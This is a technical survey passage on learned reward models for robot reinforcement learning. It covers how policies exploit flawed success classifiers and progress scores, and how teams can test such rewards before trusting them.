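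In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn that a success classifier with 95% precision on recorded data can still produce many false positives and false negatives once the robot starts to practise. A common response is to collect more images with a random policy and add hand-written rules, but they consider this too laborious. In their method, an operator watches the robot and uses a foot pedal to correct either kind of error in the reward, and the program keeps retraining the classifier on the corrected labels.

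This avoids the flattening in VICE, because real successes keep their positive labels, and it catches the false negatives that RAQ tends to miss. But someone has to watch the robot throughout, which is practical mainly when an operator is already there to take over the arm, as in this system. Zhao and colleagues consider the correction critical for all the methods they compared, so their results don't show how much it contributed. They describe errors in general and don't document a policy that learned to exploit one.

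### The wrong object

Clear cases of exploitation on real robots have come from reward models that cover many tasks. These models score a video of the robot against a written instruction, and one of their outputs can serve as a success classifier.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a real robot arm using a model called RoboReward, which both supplied the reward and decided when the task was done. RoboReward frequently gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. The policy's success rate rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward. With Robometer, their own reward model, it reached 85% in at most 45 minutes of practice. With 20 test trials each, the gap between 55% and 85% could just barely be due to chance, but the false rewards were clear. Robometer's training data addresses this problem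 by including failed attempts and videos paired with the wrong instruction, for which the correct progress score is zero.

Robometer had a milder form of the same fault. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind HIL-SERL, used Robometer to train policies in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They then ran the policies on a Franka arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

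| Reward used in training | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, re-rendered | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training on Robometer's score raised the success rate, the measure most teams would check, but nearly tripled the rate of wrong-drawer failures. That failure rate was 14 percentage points higher than for policies trained on the true signal, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so it was clearly higher, though by an uncertain amount.

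Exploitation is easier to notice when the policy never succeeds. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained on a general vision-language model's scores for a nut-assembly task collected more and more predicted reward without ever completing the task. Looking at the outcomes would have revealed the problem, whereas with the drawers, a team would have had to count the kinds of failure separately to notice it.

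In simulation, Robometer also passed the other obvious check, scoring a random success of the starting policy above a random failure 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely better than chance. The overall accuracy is high because in most failures the robot achieves very little, which is easy to recognise.

In the plate example, the false success had a higher expected score than an honest attempt. A false success can also spread without beating the real one, as long as it beats the outcomes it replaces. Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result about training that maximises reward while staying close to the starting policy. If $p_0$ is the starting probability of an attempt and $r$ is its reward, the best policy gives it a probability proportional to

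$$p_0 \, e^{r/\beta},$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. In the simulation, the starting policy succeeded 17% of the time with an average score of 0.64, and opened the wrong drawer 14% of the time with an average score of 0.61. The remaining attempts averaged about 0.18. Treating every attempt as if it had its group's average score, and setting $\beta$ to 0.5 for illustration, successes rise to 30% and wrong drawers to 23%. Both grow at the expense of the low-scoring failures. The measured figures after training were 27% and 25%.

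This explanation also implies when the problem won't arise. In a second simulated task, the robot had to stack a particular cube, and the starting policy chose between two cubes by their position. Each wrong stack therefore took the place of a right one, so wrong stacks could become more common only if they scored higher than right ones. Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong stacks would spread in one of three arrangements. They rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

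Their fix removes the reward for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, the program puts every object the instruction doesn't mention back where it started, renders the images again and has Robometer score them. A wrongly opened drawer appears closed in the new images, so opening it brings little reward. On the robot, the wrong-drawer rate stayed close to that of the starting policy. Withholding the reward whenever another object moved didn't work, because successful attempts also nudge the other drawers. Weaker optimisation only slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures.

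The repair needs a simulator, so it can't help a policy that learns directly on a physical robot. A team training such a policy can still check for the problem beforehand by running the starting policy, having a person sort the attempts from video, and seeing whether any kind of failure scores above the attempts it could replace. Luo and colleagues needed between 120 and 512 attempts for this check, compared with 5,040 in a single training run, and it gave the right answer in all nine of their studies. Few others have made such measurements. The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) describes the question of how far a robot policy can be optimised against a learned reward before the score stops tracking the task as largely undeveloped. Most of the existing evidence on resistance to exploitation comes from the developers of each reward model.

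## Reward models that cover many tasks

Most success classifiers work for only one task. Johannsmeier and Narang's, for example, needs about 4,500 new labelled images whenever the task changes. Robometer and RoboReward, the models behind the wrong-drawer and wrong-object failures, belong to a newer kind meant to cover any task someone can describe. Such a model is usually a vision-language model (VLM), a large network trained on images and text from the internet. It takes a video of the robot and a written instruction, and returns either a yes-or-no judgement of success or a progress score, typically between 0 and 1.

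Researchers build these models in three ways. The first, which takes the fewest resources, is to prompt an existing VLM and use the answer it writes. The second is to read the probabilities the VLM assigns to possible answers instead of its written answer. The third, which takes the most resources, is to train the VLM further on labeled robot videos that include failures.

### Prompting an existing model

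Generative value learning (GVL), which Ma and colleagues published in 2024, shuffles frames from a video and asks a VLM to estimate the percentage of the task completed in each. It then puts the percentages back in the frames' original order. Without the shuffling, the VLM could produce a plausible answer by counting upwards, whatever the frames showed.

Researchers usually check progress scores with value-order correlation, which compares the scores with the order of the frames in videos of successful attempts. It is 1 if the scores rise from start to finish and about 0 if they are unrelated to time. In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) measured 0.57 for GVL with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 0.22 with the open model Qwen3-VL-8B and about 0 with another open model, Molmo2-8B.

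Asking a vision-language model only whether the robot has succeeded is simpler, but it produces many false positives. *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, the paper whose nut-assembly policy collected rewards without ever finishing the task, measured this on a simulated can-moving task. Qwen3-VL-8B accepted every clip of a finished task, but it also accepted 26% of the unfinished ones. It often reported success as soon as the robot had picked up the can.

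The remedy in that paper, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction before the robot starts to practise. It needs 3 to 10 demonstrations in which a person has marked when the task is done. The program cuts each demonstration off at every time step, which turns a few videos into many labelled clips. A second VLM then sees some of the clips that the first one misjudged and proposes a new instruction. The program keeps the new instruction if it improves

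$$\text{share of unfinished clips rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of finished clips accepted},$$

and repeats this 100 times.

The second term has a tiny weight because false positives are much worse than false negatives. But this weighting also gives a score of 1.000 to an instruction that makes the VLM reject everything, far above the original instruction's 0.749. A search that reaches such an instruction rarely finds a better one, so Demo2Reward runs ten searches and keeps the best result. For the can, the best instruction removed all the false positives on the demonstrations and still accepted 69% of the finished clips, for a score of 1.007. The winning instructions describe colours and positions in detail but are sometimes wrong; one describes a blue stick as red, apparently because the VLM identifies it as red.

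On a real Franka arm putting a lid on a pot, policies trained with the tuned instruction did about as well as policies trained with a hand-written success check, averaged over three training runs. After about 100 attempts, their success rate was about 20% higher than with the original instruction. In simulation, the tuned instruction beat the original and came close to the true reward on some tasks, such as pushing a mug under a coffee machine. However, all the failures used for tuning were unfinished parts of successful demonstrations. None showed the robot handling the wrong object, so the tuning could not correct that mistake.

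### Reading the token probability

Chen and colleagues argue that open VLMs understand robot videos better than GVL's results suggest, and that they are simply bad at writing numbers. Their method, TOPReward, therefore never asks for a number. It works as follows:

1. Take the video up to time $t$ and add a sentence stating that it shows a robot completing the instruction.
2. Ask the VLM whether this statement is true, and stop just before it answers.
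3. Read the probability that the next token (a word or piece of a word) is "True". Its logarithm is the score, $r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid \text{video up to } t, \text{instruction})$.
4. Repeat this for a series of evenly spaced times to get a progress curve.

Suppose the probability of "True" at four points in an attempt is 0.01, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.8. The scores are −4.61, −3.00, −0.92 and −0.22. To draw a curve from 0 to 1, the program subtracts the attempt's lowest score from each score and divides by the range, which gives 0, 0.37, 0.84 and 1. This rescaling needs the whole video, so it can't supply a reward while the robot is moving. It can also make a failed attempt look successful, because an attempt whose probability rose only from 0.01 to 0.02 would also end at 1.

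The unscaled scores do depend on the instruction. For 150 successful videos, the average score was −1.68 (a probability of about 19%) with the correct instruction and −5.04 (about 0.6%) with an instruction from another task. Counting a video as a success only if its probability is above 50% would therefore reject many real successes.

To judge success, Chen and colleagues standardise two quantities over all the test videos and add them. The first is the rise in the log odds of "True" against "False" between the first three and the last three points of the video. The second is the log odds of "Yes" against "No" when the VLM is asked directly whether the whole video completes the task.

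They tested this on 279 robot episodes, 150 successes and 129 failures, and reported the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC-AUC). The curve plots the share of successes accepted against the share of failures accepted as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

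| Method | Parameters of the VLM | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | 32 billion | 0.965 |
| TOPReward | 8 billion | 0.939 |
| Robometer | 4 billion | 0.930 |
| GVL | 8 billion | 0.728 |

The successes and failures here form 19,350 pairs. The larger TOPReward model puts about 680 of them in the wrong order, compared with about 1,350 for Robometer. The gap between Robometer and the smaller, 8-billion-parameter TOPReward model could be due to chance. The comparison is also a little unfair to GVL, because its score is the value-order correlation of each video, which wasn't designed to detect success.

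Liang and colleagues, who developed Robometer, found the opposite ranking on their own videos, where Robometer had a value-order correlation of 0.94 and TOPReward 0.40. On Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TOPReward reached 0.94 and Robometer 0.86. TOPReward is very sensitive to prompt format, which could explain part of the discrepancy. When Chen and colleagues put the same question into the usual chat template, TOPReward's correlation using Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 0.945 to 0.50.

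The gains on a real robot were modest. For each of six tasks on an SO-100 arm, Chen and colleagues collected 50 demonstrations and fine-tuned a pretrained policy by behaviour cloning, with each step weighted by

$$\min\big(e^{0.2\,(r_t - r_{t-1})},\; 2\big).$$

A step after which "True" became twice as likely gets a weight of 1.15, and a step needs a 32-fold rise to get the maximum weight of 2. Counting partial successes, the weighted policies scored 40.7 out of 60 across all trials, compared with 28.7 for ordinary cloning. With ten trials per task, a gain on a single task, such as from 7 to 10, could easily be luck. But the weighted policy did better on all six tasks, which would happen about one time in 64 if the weights made no difference.

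These tests show that TOPReward's score can pick out the useful parts of demonstrations. None of them trained a policy to maximise the score, which would be a much harder test of it.

### Making failures out of successes

Training a VLM on labelled robot videos should help, but the large public datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) used two methods to create failure examples from successful videos.

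The first way keeps the video and changes the instruction. If the robot put a pepper in a pot on the stove, the video is a complete failure at cleaning the pot and a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf. One language model describes the video and plans instructions for which the video should get successively higher scores. A second model writes the instructions, and the first rejects inconsistent ones. The second way keeps the instruction and cuts the video off before the task is finished.

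Each example gets a score from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (everything done), with 4 for an attempt that misses one minor requirement. Lee and colleagues added real failures from RoboArena, a collection of policy tests that people had scored. They trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL on about 45,000 examples. Each model takes a video of a whole attempt as input and predicts the score at the end.

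The test set, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 examples with instructions that don't appear in the training set, and a person checked every label. The measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and the correct score. If all five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2.

| Model | All test examples | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
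| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| RoboReward 4B, trained without manufactured failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training on the manufactured failures made a large difference overall but none on RoboArena, where the failures are real. This is partly because the training data already included real failures from RoboArena's type of robot. But most of the other failures in the test set came from the same two procedures as the training data, so the overall result is weak evidence about real failures on other robots. GPT-5 mini's second place may also overstate its ability, since it checked the labels before a person did.

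The robot experiments are better evidence. Lee and colleagues started from a policy trained on many tasks and let a WidowX arm practise two tasks for 6,000 steps each, with one reward at the end of each attempt. They tested every policy 20 times.

| Source of the reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
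| A person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward clearly beat the Gemini model on the monkey task. RoboReward did worse than a person on both tasks, though with 20 trials, gaps of this size could be due to chance. The Gemini model made basic mistakes. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 to one that opened it. It also gave full marks when the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel.

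RoboReward's accuracy varies a lot between robots and scenes. Its error on one two-armed robot was 1.39, about twice its average. In the simulated tests of *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, policies trained on RoboReward's scores achieved almost nothing, perhaps because RoboReward's training videos all came from real robots.

### Comparing whole attempts

Robometer deals with failures differently. A successful demonstration is easy to label with progress, for instance by giving the frame halfway through a score of 0.5. In a failed attempt, the right score may go up and down, and a person would need a long time to label each frame. But the failed attempt is obviously worse than a successful one at the same task.

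Liang and colleagues therefore trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to predict, for each frame of a video, how far the task has progressed and whether it is done. Given two videos and an instruction, the model also predicts which video follows the instruction better. Some pairs show a success and a failure at the same task, and others show two different tasks. They made more pairs by playing part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work. They reduced every video to eight frames so that the model couldn't use length as a clue. The training set has over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and from people.

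The comparisons affect Kendall's tau, which measures how well the final scores rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts. It is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The test videos came from three universities and weren't in the training data.

| Training | Value-order correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
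| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The ranking improved greatly, but the value-order correlation hardly changed. A model can follow successful demonstrations almost perfectly and still be poor at recognising failures, so this correlation is a weak guide to how useful a reward will be. RoboReward 4B had a tau of 0.50. Robometer had a tau of 0.55 when it learned from RoboReward's data instead of its own, so its larger data set seems to account for more of Robometer's lead than its new training method does. RoboReward's five-level scores also produce more ties, which add nothing to tau.

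Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 85% on a task in which the robot had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. During practice, RoboReward detected success correctly 6 times and falsely 45 times, while Robometer detected it correctly 18 times and never falsely. In a second task, the robot had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on, and the reward model was used to determine when to move on to the lid. Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%. With RoboReward it stayed at 20%, because the model often classified corn that had landed near the pot as a success.

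This comparison put RoboReward at a disadvantage. Liang and colleagues used the 4-billion-parameter version, which is less accurate than the one Lee and colleagues ran on their robot. They also used it to check for success during each attempt, although it was built to score finished attempts.

Robometer can also help without further policy training. In one test, a video model generated several possible futures and the robot carried out the one that Robometer scored highest, which raised the success rate on a cluttered table from 20% to 70%.

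### Learning progress from the order of frames

Some progress models use a picture of the goal instead of an instruction, and learn from the order of frames alone. Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, in *PROGRESSOR* (2025), train a network on three frames of a successful video: a starting frame $i$, a goal frame $g$, and a frame $j$ between them. The target is

$$\frac{j - i}{g - i},$$

so frame 30 on the way from frame 0 to frame 120 counts as 25% progress. The network predicts a mean and a spread, and the reward is the mean minus a penalty for uncertainty. Nobody has to label anything, so one network can learn from videos of many tasks.

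A policy can exploit a progress network trained only on successes, just as it can exploit a fixed success classifier. In *On-Robot Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Contrastive Rewards* (Biza, Weng and colleagues, 2024), a progress model gave a high value to a state in which the arm had left the cube on the table, because the arm's pose matched the goal image.

PROGRESSOR corrects its scores while the robot practises. Each time it retrains the network, it sets the targets for frames from the robot's recent attempts to 90% of the network's current estimates, and it continues to train on the success videos. If the network matched its targets in every round, a false score of 0.8 would fall to 0.28 after ten rounds.

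This correction has the same weakness as VICE, since it also lowers the scores of real successes. In one of six simulated tasks, moving the gripper to a target, the policy succeeded early and then got worse. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that the correction was penalising good behaviour. It helped a great deal on harder tasks such as opening a door.

They tested the correction only in simulation. On a real UR5 arm, they trained the network on videos of people in kitchens, then froze it and used it to weight demonstrations for behaviour cloning. Half of the 40 demonstrations per task were failures. On average over four tasks, the resulting policies did better than those weighted by GVL or by two other visual rewards, and ordinary cloning did poorly.

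Biza and colleagues corrected a progress model during practice on real robots. Their program uses a separate success check and lowers the scores only of states from the ends of failed attempts, so it doesn't lower the scores of real successes. A Franka arm learned to pick up a soft toy and to open a kettle, and a Spot robot learned to open a drawer, each in about one to two hours. The robots didn't learn the tasks from the success signal alone.

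### Progress scores and success judgements

Like one of the penalties in guided cost learning, labelling progress by time assumes that the demonstrator gets steadily closer to the goal, which is rarely quite true. If someone takes eight seconds to carry a plate to the rack and two seconds to fit it into the slot, a plate held above the rack gets a progress label of 0.8, even though the hard part hasn't started. The labels also keep rising while a demonstrator pauses or tries a second grip.

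A success judgement assumes less, only that the demonstration ends in success and that someone knows when the success happened. Identifying that moment takes some care, because operators often keep recording after the task is done. Liang and colleagues watched ten videos from each of their data sources to estimate when the task was usually finished. In most sources this was about 95% of the way through, but in one it was 70%.

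Progress scores can be easier to learn from than success judgements. In simulated tests by Lee and colleagues, policies trained on learned progress scores improved almost as fast as policies trained on the true reward, while policies trained on a learned success judgement did clearly worse. One likely reason is that a near miss already earns most of the reward under a progress score, so mistaking it for a success changes the reward only slightly.

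The same property lets a policy earn rewards without finishing the task. Suppose an attempt can last up to 240 steps but ends at the first success. Two policies make steady progress to 0.9 over 60 steps, then one holds still and the other finishes the task on the next step. The table shows the total undiscounted reward for each.

| Reward at each step | Holds at 0.9 | Finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 189 | 28 |
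| Change in progress | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Progress minus 1, with no subtraction on success | −51 | −32 |

If the reward at each step is the progress itself, the robot loses later rewards by finishing, because finishing ends the attempt. Biza and colleagues avoid this by rewarding the change in progress. The last row shows the reward that Liang and colleagues used for the bowl. It is negative on almost every step before a success, so the robot has a reason to finish quickly.

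Neither correction is enough if finishing is risky. Suppose trying to finish works 70% of the time, and otherwise the robot drops the object and its progress falls to 0.2 for the rest of the attempt. If the reward is the change in progress, trying earns 0.76 on average and holding still earns 0.9. With the reward in the last row, trying averages about −75, also worse than holding still. With either reward, trying is better only if it works more than about 87% of the time. End-of-attempt scores have a similar problem. If a failed attempt gets 1 and the robot can reliably get 4 with a near miss, aiming for a 5 raises the average score only if it works more than 75% of the time.

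It is safer to reward success separately and use progress only as the potential in potential-based shaping, with the potential set to zero when the attempt ends. The robot that held still then loses its 0.9 at the end, and the best policy is the same as with the success reward alone. A progress score can speed up learning, but training still requires a reliable test of whether the task is done.

### The strongest results on robots

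Among these models, Robometer has the strongest published result from practice on a real robot, the rise from 20% to 85% on the bowl task. RoboReward's rise from 10% to 80% on the drawer is about as large. The two results come from different arms, tasks and starting policies, so they don't show which model is better. They also don't show that the policies learned only what was intended, since Robometer made wrong-drawer failures more common in the tests described earlier.

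Systems that use classifiers trained for a single task, such as HIL-SERL and PAKT, still produce more reliable policies, even on tasks that demand more precision. But those systems also relied on an operator's corrections, whereas in Robometer's experiments a person only had to put the objects back between attempts.

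## How to test a learned reward

Robometer passed the two checks that most teams rely on, overall accuracy and a rising success rate, even though training on its scores made wrong-drawer failures more common. Several other tests exist, but none catches every way a reward can fail.

### Accuracy on held-out data

The cheapest test compares the learned reward $\hat R$ with correct labels $R$ on data that played no part in its training. Let $e$ be the average error. A policy trained on $\hat R$ will visit some states more often than they occur in the data. If it visits none of them more than $C$ times as often, then

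$$\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,|\hat R - R| \;\leq\; C \sum_{s,a} d_{\text{data}}(s,a)\,|\hat R - R| \;=\; C e,$$

where $d_\pi$ is the share of its time that the policy spends on each state and action, and $d_{\text{data}}$ is their share of the data. With $e = 0.001$ and $C = 500$, the policy's average error can reach 0.5.

For example, suppose a success classifier's only mistake is to score a plate held in front of the camera as 1 instead of 0. If this pose makes up 0.1% of the test images, the average error on them is 0.001. On images from a policy that spends half its time in the pose, the average error is 0.5. If the pose never occurs in the test images, $C$ is infinite and the test gives no bound.

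Regret also depends on how well the data cover the best policy. If training fully succeeded, the trained policy earns at least as much learned reward as the truly best one, so its regret per step is at most the sum of the learned reward's average errors on the two policies. A low test error therefore guarantees low regret if the data cover the behaviour of both policies. Luo and colleagues, who ran the drawer experiments, cite *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2025) for the point that a low prediction error need not mean low regret after optimisation.

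The gap can be large in practice. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained rewards for simulated robots on 52,326 comparisons between pairs of attempts, then trained policies on the learned rewards and on the true ones.

| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
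|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the feeding data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward therefore depended on the signed distance between spoon and mouth and kept increasing as the spoon moved past the mouth, so the robot learned to move the spoon behind the person's head. Higher validation accuracy didn't reliably lead to better policies. Some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% that had learned from less data.

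Robometer's overall accuracy hid its weakness on wrong drawers because, as Luo and colleagues show, it is a weighted average over the kinds of failure. Wrong-drawer failures were 17% of all the starting policy's failures, so the average was roughly

$$0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85.$$

The overall figure is an average, and it would still have been 0.76 if Robometer had ranked every wrong-drawer failure above every success. The success-detection scores above 0.9 that Chen and colleagues report for TOPReward and Robometer are averages of the same kind.

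### Keeping the policy near the data

Since the trouble comes from a large $C$, one remedy is to keep the policy close to behaviour on which the reward is known to be accurate. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove what this achieves. They start from a base policy, such as one cloned from demonstrations, and assume that the learned and true rewards have a correlation of $r$ over the states and actions it visits. For a new policy, let $\Delta$ be the gain in true reward over the base policy and $\hat\Delta$ the gain in learned reward, each per step and in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

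$$\Delta \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\hat\Delta - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The divergence $\chi^2$ measures how much the new policy's visits differ from the base policy's. It equals the ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the base policy's, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1.

If $r$ is 0.9 and the learned reward has risen by 2 standard deviations, the theorem guarantees that the true reward has also risen as long as $\chi^2$ is below about 21. The policy that spends half its time in a pose found in 0.1% of the data has a $\chi^2$ of about 249, so the learned reward would have to rise by 6.9 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement in the true reward.

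The common penalty on differences in the policy's choice of actions doesn't give this guarantee, because small changes in action can add up and take the robot to very different states. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties in a small simulated world where a robot waters tomatoes. The flawed reward also gave the robot credit for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared watered. The base policy had a true reward of 5.9, and training without a penalty lowered it to 2.4. The best penalty on actions raised it to 6.3, and the best penalty on visited states and actions raised it to 9.2. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

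There are two reasons for caution. In practice, a discriminator has to estimate the divergence, and a policy can exploit the discriminator's errors too. When Tien and colleagues added such a penalty, using a different divergence, their policies performed even worse than before. The guarantee also covers only what the true reward measures. Robometer's training in the simulated drawer task was an improvement if only success counts, but if each wrongly opened drawer subtracted as much as a success added, the average would have fallen from about 0.03 to 0.02.

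### Measuring the distance between two rewards

When the true reward is available, as in a benchmark, it seems natural to compare it with the learned one number by number. But two rewards can differ greatly in their numbers and still train the same policy, because of shaping and scale. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, remove both before comparing. Their distance, EPIC, takes three steps:

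1. Choose a broad set of transitions on which to compare the rewards, and distributions from which to draw random states $S$, $S'$ and actions $A$.
2. Replace each reward with a standard version, 
$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$
3. Compute the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard versions over the chosen transitions. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

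Any potential cancels in the second step. For instance, raising the potential of $s'$ raises the first term and lowers $\gamma R(s',A,S')$ by the same amount. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so the distance is 0 for equivalent rewards. It is 0.22 for a correlation of 0.9, and 1 for exactly opposite rewards.

EPIC also bounds regret, even under different dynamics, but the bound contains a factor $K$ that plays the same role as $C$. The bound is $16K$ times the distance, times the size of the reward, divided by $1-\gamma$. With $K = 500$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward of size 1, it is 800,000 times the distance, although no return could exceed about 100.

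The choice of transitions also affects the distance. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which is correct everywhere in a maze except at one spot behind a wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on an expert's transitions and 0.017 on a random policy's. Only a mixture of the two policies reached the spot often enough to raise the distance to 0.40. Policies trained on Mirage scored −30, compared with −5 for those trained on the true reward.

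Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, add the environment's dynamics. One version of their method standardises a reward by computing

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big],$$

where $V$ is the value of each state under some fixed policy, such as a random one. It then divides the result by its overall size and measures the distance between the two standardised rewards. This treats rewards as equal if they differ only in how they divide the same average reward among an action's possible outcomes. A STARC distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies identically in that environment. Skalse and colleagues also prove that a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, which isn't true of EPIC under their definition of regret.

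The room with two doors shows how STARC and EPIC differ. In the original room, the learned reward with a potential of 5 at $s_1$ ranks all policies correctly, so its STARC distance from the true reward is 0. In the rebuilt room, it ranks them in the opposite order, and its STARC distance is the maximum possible. EPIC ignores the dynamics and gives a distance of about 0.80, measured over the original room's four moves. EPIC gives the better warning if nobody knows where the robot will work, but it is needlessly strict if the room will stay the same.

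Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, STARC's correlation with regret was 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. STARC is harder to estimate in continuous environments. On a simulated reaching arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, when it should have been 0. A reward with a second, false target was further away, at 1.26, so with this much noise only the ranking of the distances is informative.

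Both methods need a reference reward, and a team that already had one for its real task would not need to learn another. They are therefore most useful in a simulation of the task where the true reward is known. Gleave and colleagues also suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and trusting the largest group that agree. Their agreement is weaker evidence if all the methods learned from the same photographs, since they could share mistakes.

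### Training a new policy on the finished reward

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) points out that most evaluations test only the policy trained alongside the reward. A better test is to freeze the reward and train a new policy from scratch. When Finn and colleagues did this, the pouring score fell to 34%. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, the policy that AIRL trained alongside its state-only reward scored −5.4, close to the −5.2 scored by a policy trained on the true reward. But a new policy trained on the finished reward scored −27.3.

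A reward can also look worse than it is when judged by the policy trained alongside it. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) compares rewards learned for Arctic shipping routes. With one method, the policy trained alongside the reward reached its goal only 4% of the time, although the finished reward could train a better one. Policies trained on GAIL's frozen discriminator reached 62% of new goals, even though the discriminator should in theory end up uninformative. With another reward, the success rate peaked at 38.5% and then fell to 17.5% as the policy learned to loiter where the reward was high. A single test would have missed either the peak or the later exploitation.

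The length of training therefore matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses human feedback to correct flawed rewards. Retraining from new random starts with the repaired rewards produced near-optimal policies in three simulated tasks. In one of them, managing blood glucose, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

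If the new policy fails, the problem could be the reward or the training. To find out which, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score both the failed policy and a policy that did the task well. The failed policy scored higher in all three of their tasks, so better training would not have helped. A robotics team can run the same test by scoring its demonstrations against the failed policy.

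Success in the original environment is still limited evidence that a learned reward is correct. Suppose the reward should rank a plate in the rack highest, a plate on the counter second and a plate on the floor last, but the learned reward ranks the floor above the counter. The robot racks the plate as long as the rack has room. When the rack is full, it drops the plate on the floor. A test in a changed environment, such as the one with the disabled ant, can reveal these errors if the change is large enough. Villin and colleagues found that all the methods, including plain imitation, did about equally well when the environments were equivalent. As the environments became more diverse, methods that had learned from only one of them increasingly stalled.

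### Inspecting what the reward responds to

Training a new policy takes a lot of computation, so it would help to find faults by examining the reward directly. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), Michaud, Gleave and Russell used saliency maps, which show how much the reward changes when each part of the input changes slightly. They then tested their guesses about the reward on hand-made inputs.

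In one experiment, the true reward was 1 when an agent covered a goal square. The saliency map showed that the learned reward hardly used the image from before the move, which it needed to determine where the goal had been. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the learned reward depended only on whether a goal was visible. When they erased the goal from the image, the learned reward rose to about 1, even though the agent was nowhere near the goal's position. In the video game Seaquest, the learned reward mainly responded to the score display.

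These faults didn't always hurt the policy much. In a new environment with two goals, the first reward gave very different numbers from the true one, yet the policy trained on it did almost as well. It would have failed badly if the agent had been able to remove the goals. Inspection can reveal what a reward depends on, but it doesn't predict what a policy will do with it, and a clean result doesn't prove that the reward is sound. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) extends inspection from single inputs to whole trajectories.

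It is easy to stage scenes that test a robot's success classifier. If the task is to put a plate in a rack, a tester can remove the plate, cover the slot, leave the plate beside the rack, or close the empty gripper in the finished position, and check whether the score stays high. An hour of this could show that the classifier relies on the gripper or the background, a problem that hundreds of ordinary test images would miss.

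### A procedure for a robotics team

**The first step is to choose an independent measure of success.** It should use information that neither the policy nor the reward model receives, and it stops being independent once a team trains on it. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots using only a video model's scores, measures success on real robots by external criteria, such as whether a drawer is closed to within a tolerance. The reward model's own success test is a poor substitute. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments, Robometer's test labeled 73% of successes and 89% of wrong-drawer failures as successes. The independent measure should also record the kind of failure, and contact force if force matters.

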